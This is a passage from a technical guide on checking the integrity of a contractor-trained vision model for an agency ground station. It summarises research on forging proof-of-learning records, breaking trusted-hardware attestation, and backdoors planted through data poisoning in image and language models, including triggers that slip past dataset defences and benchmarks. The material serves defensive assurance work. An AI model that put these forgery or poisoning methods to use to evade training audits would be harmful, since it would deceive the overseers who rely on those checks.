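Proof-of-learning needs less compute because it checks only parts of a training run, and does so approximately. The trainer saves checkpoints and records which examples it used between them. The verifier repeats some of the intervals, often those with the largest weight changes, and accepts the proof if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) addresses false claims to have trained a model, so it counts a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computation than producing the real proof. This approach is better suited to settling disputes over who trained a model than to detecting poisoning, because a contractor who does all the training on poisoned data has no need to forge the proof.

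The method has also proved weak against forgery. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presents attacks by a forger who has the final weights and can modify the training data. The forger makes small changes to the examples so that training on them appears to lead to those weights. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how such a forger can save work by training honestly for a few steps and then jumping to the final weights in a single step.

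Even without a forgery, the verifier has to trust the intervals it didn't check and the tolerance it chose. Donaghy and colleagues point out that such a check can miss a backdoor because a few examples may be enough to create one. Proof-of-learning takes little compute to verify, which makes it useful for spotting careless record-keeping, but it is weak evidence that a capable attacker hasn't tampered with the training.

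### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation followed its stated rules without revealing the private data or weights. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints that bind the trainer to specific data and weights. The software then turns each training step into equations over whole numbers modulo a prime, using lookup tables for operations that are hard to write as such equations. The trainer then produces a proof that all the equations hold.

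Many of these systems use sumcheck, which suits the long sums in matrix multiplication. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^*n* terms to *n* short rounds. In each round, the verifier issues a random challenge that a cheating trainer is very unlikely to answer correctly. A sum of about a billion terms needs 30 rounds, so checking is fast.

Making the proof is slow. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving each fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, when training adapters rather than the whole model. For image recognition, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Kaizen, a system that needs about 15 minutes per step on the network VGG-11. If the contractor trained for 12 passes over 60,000 pictures in batches of 64, proving the roughly 11,250 steps at Kaizen's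 speed would take nearly four months.

According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is harder to prove than a single prediction because a run has many steps that depend on one another and usually involves randomness. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* adds that the proof also has to cover the updates to the weights and the internal state of the training program.

Liang and colleagues prove a test result rather than the training run. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Verification took less than half a second. The proof doesn't cover the training data, and a backdoor stays hidden unless the auditor's material happens to contain the trigger.

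The verifier of any such proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and on software that encodes the computation correctly. If the programmers leave out a necessary equation, a false run can pass verification. Some systems use elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break, while others use hash functions.

The proof also has to apply to the delivered file. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so Liang and colleagues convert the weights before committing to them, and the commitment is therefore not the SHA-256 digest in the signed manifest. Someone has to show that the committed weights were converted from the delivered file, or the contractor could prove one model sound and deliver another.

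### Training in protected hardware

Protected hardware, such as the trusted execution environments in the Atlas prototype, gives faster assurance. The processor runs the training program in isolated memory and signs a report on it with a key built into the chip. The program can add the digests of its inputs and outputs to the report. In Atlas, training took less than 8% longer.

Xia and colleagues summarize the drawback as having to trust the hardware vendor and the implementation of the protected area. In 2018, researchers broke that protection with an attack called Foreshadow, which extracted the private attestation key from an Intel processor. With that key, an attacker can sign a convincing report about a program that never ran in protected memory. Intel issued fixes, but reports made on unpatched machines remain doubtful. The contractor should record the processor model and firmware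 version with each run, so that the agency can identify affected AI models when researchers find another flaw.

The verifier also has to know what the approved training program does. If the program omits some inputs from its list, the hardware will still report the approved digest, so somebody has to read the code before approving it.

Protected hardware mainly guards against outsiders, such as a cloud company's staff. If the agency worries most about the contractor itself, repeating the process independently is more convincing because it doesn't depend on one chip maker's key.

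### A faithful run on poisoned data

All these methods aim to establish that W = T(D), where D is the training data, T the stated training procedure and W the resulting weights. If D contains pictures that teach the model to overlook a certain truck, the model will overlook it, and a perfect proof will still show that the weights were computed correctly. Donaghy and colleagues make the same point about bias. Their audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but an auditor can use it to identify exactly which data to examine for them.

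Examining the data may not be enough to stop poisoning. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences that work on the dataset, and none consistently stopped their attack. One defence gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to remove suspicious examples. Another had a different model rewrite every answer. Tests of the trained model sometimes revealed a problem, but worked less well when the behaviour depended on a password. The researchers recommend combining provenance records, checks on the dataset as a whole, and audits of the trained model.

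Examining each source separately can also mislead. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that did little on their own but created a backdoor when combined with clean examples. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on 500 digits that had a white patch and the wrong label, along with some correctly labelled digits of other kinds. The patch then caused the classifier to give 9.8% of those other digits the attacker's label. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%.

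Clarke and colleagues suggest that if every example of a task carries the trigger, nothing in the training data links the odd behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task. Clean examples of the same task supply the contrast. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones.

The contractor trains the vehicle model on 5a17, a set that combines two collections, 91d4 and e07b. Test models trained on each collection separately could show nothing wrong even if training on both creates a backdoor. A supplier's signed statement that its collection passed such a test is therefore weak evidence about the combined set. The contractor should test models trained on the combination and repeat the tests whenever it adds a collection, even one it trusts.

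### Narrowing the suspects

Signatures can't keep poison out of the training data, but they help after someone has discovered a problem. Suppose analysts find that the vehicle model misses trucks with a certain roof pattern. Without signatures, anyone who handled the file could be responsible, from the picture suppliers to the station's own administrators. If the files on disk still match the contractor's signature, investigators can set aside tampering during transfer and storage, and concentrate on what happened before signing or after the model was loaded into memory.

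Signed records of the earlier steps narrow the search further. The investigators can test the fine-tuned model, c8e2, for the same fault. If it also misses the trucks, the compression step did not introduce the fault. If the original weights, 3b90, find the trucks, the investigators would then suspect the fine-tuning run and its pictures. This works only if the contractor has kept the intermediate files, since a digest alone can't be tested.

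An insider also has more trouble hiding. CoSAI notes that an attacker may have to compromise several parties, such as the system that produces the model and the one that issues signing certificates.

### Recalling every affected model

If the agency learns that the supplier of e07b was hostile, it has to find every model that used those pictures. It searches the attestations for any step with e07b as an input, then repeats the search with that step's output. In the example, e07b leads to the combined set 5a17, then to the fine-tuned model c8e2 and the delivered model 7c1e. If a ground station later fine-tuned 7c1e on its own pictures and signed a record of this, the search finds that model too.

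The search misses any model whose maker left e07b out of the record. It also returns models that the pictures did not harm, because a shared source shows only exposure. Listing too many models is usually the right kind of error for a first response, because the agency can restrict them all quickly and then test which ones have the fault.

The contractor may want to repair the model instead of retraining it without e07b. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) measured what eight published repair methods do to image classifiers with no working backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by an average of 0.13 to 5.7 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. A repair also creates new weights, so the station can't rely on the old test results.

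### Tying test results to the weights

If a test report includes the model's digest, the station can confirm that it is running the weights the laboratory tested. Comparing the digests catches ordinary mistakes as well as fraud. If the contractor tests the fine-tuned model, c8e2, and delivers the compressed one, 7c1e, the assessor can see from the mismatch that nobody has tested the delivered file.

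The link makes the test results applicable, but it doesn't make the tests better at finding backdoors. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. For the vehicle model, if the roof pattern appears in one picture out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 random pictures has only about a 1% chance of including it. Testers need to search deliberately for unusual triggers, and even then they can't try every possible pattern.

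### What an assessor may conclude

An assessor can easily read too much into a passed check, because the verification software reports success, the evidence for SI-7 is complete, and the model's page may have a badge. DoD's tailoring guide adds to the confusion by warning about backdoors alongside its advice on model integrity checks, which detect only backdoors added after signing.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone corrupted the model before signing and a separate 3% chance that someone changed the files afterwards. The chance of a bad model is then about 5%. A valid signature from an uncompromised key removes nearly all of the 3% but none of the 2%. An assessor who treats a valid signature as proof of safety overlooks the remaining risk. These percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for a real model, but the same reasoning applies to any numbers.

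On balance, the ground station should still require signatures. They take seconds or minutes of computing time, remove a real risk and make recalls possible. But they do harm if they replace work on the data, for example if a programme office cuts the review of picture suppliers because every delivery now arrives signed.

The wording of the assessment can prevent much of the confusion. The assessor can write "files match release 7c1e, signed by the contractor's build server" instead of "model verified". The evidence on picture sources, labelling and tests for hidden behaviour should each have a separate entry with its own named reviewer. If nobody has examined the labels, that entry should read "not assessed", so the authorizing official sees the gap next to the passed signature check.
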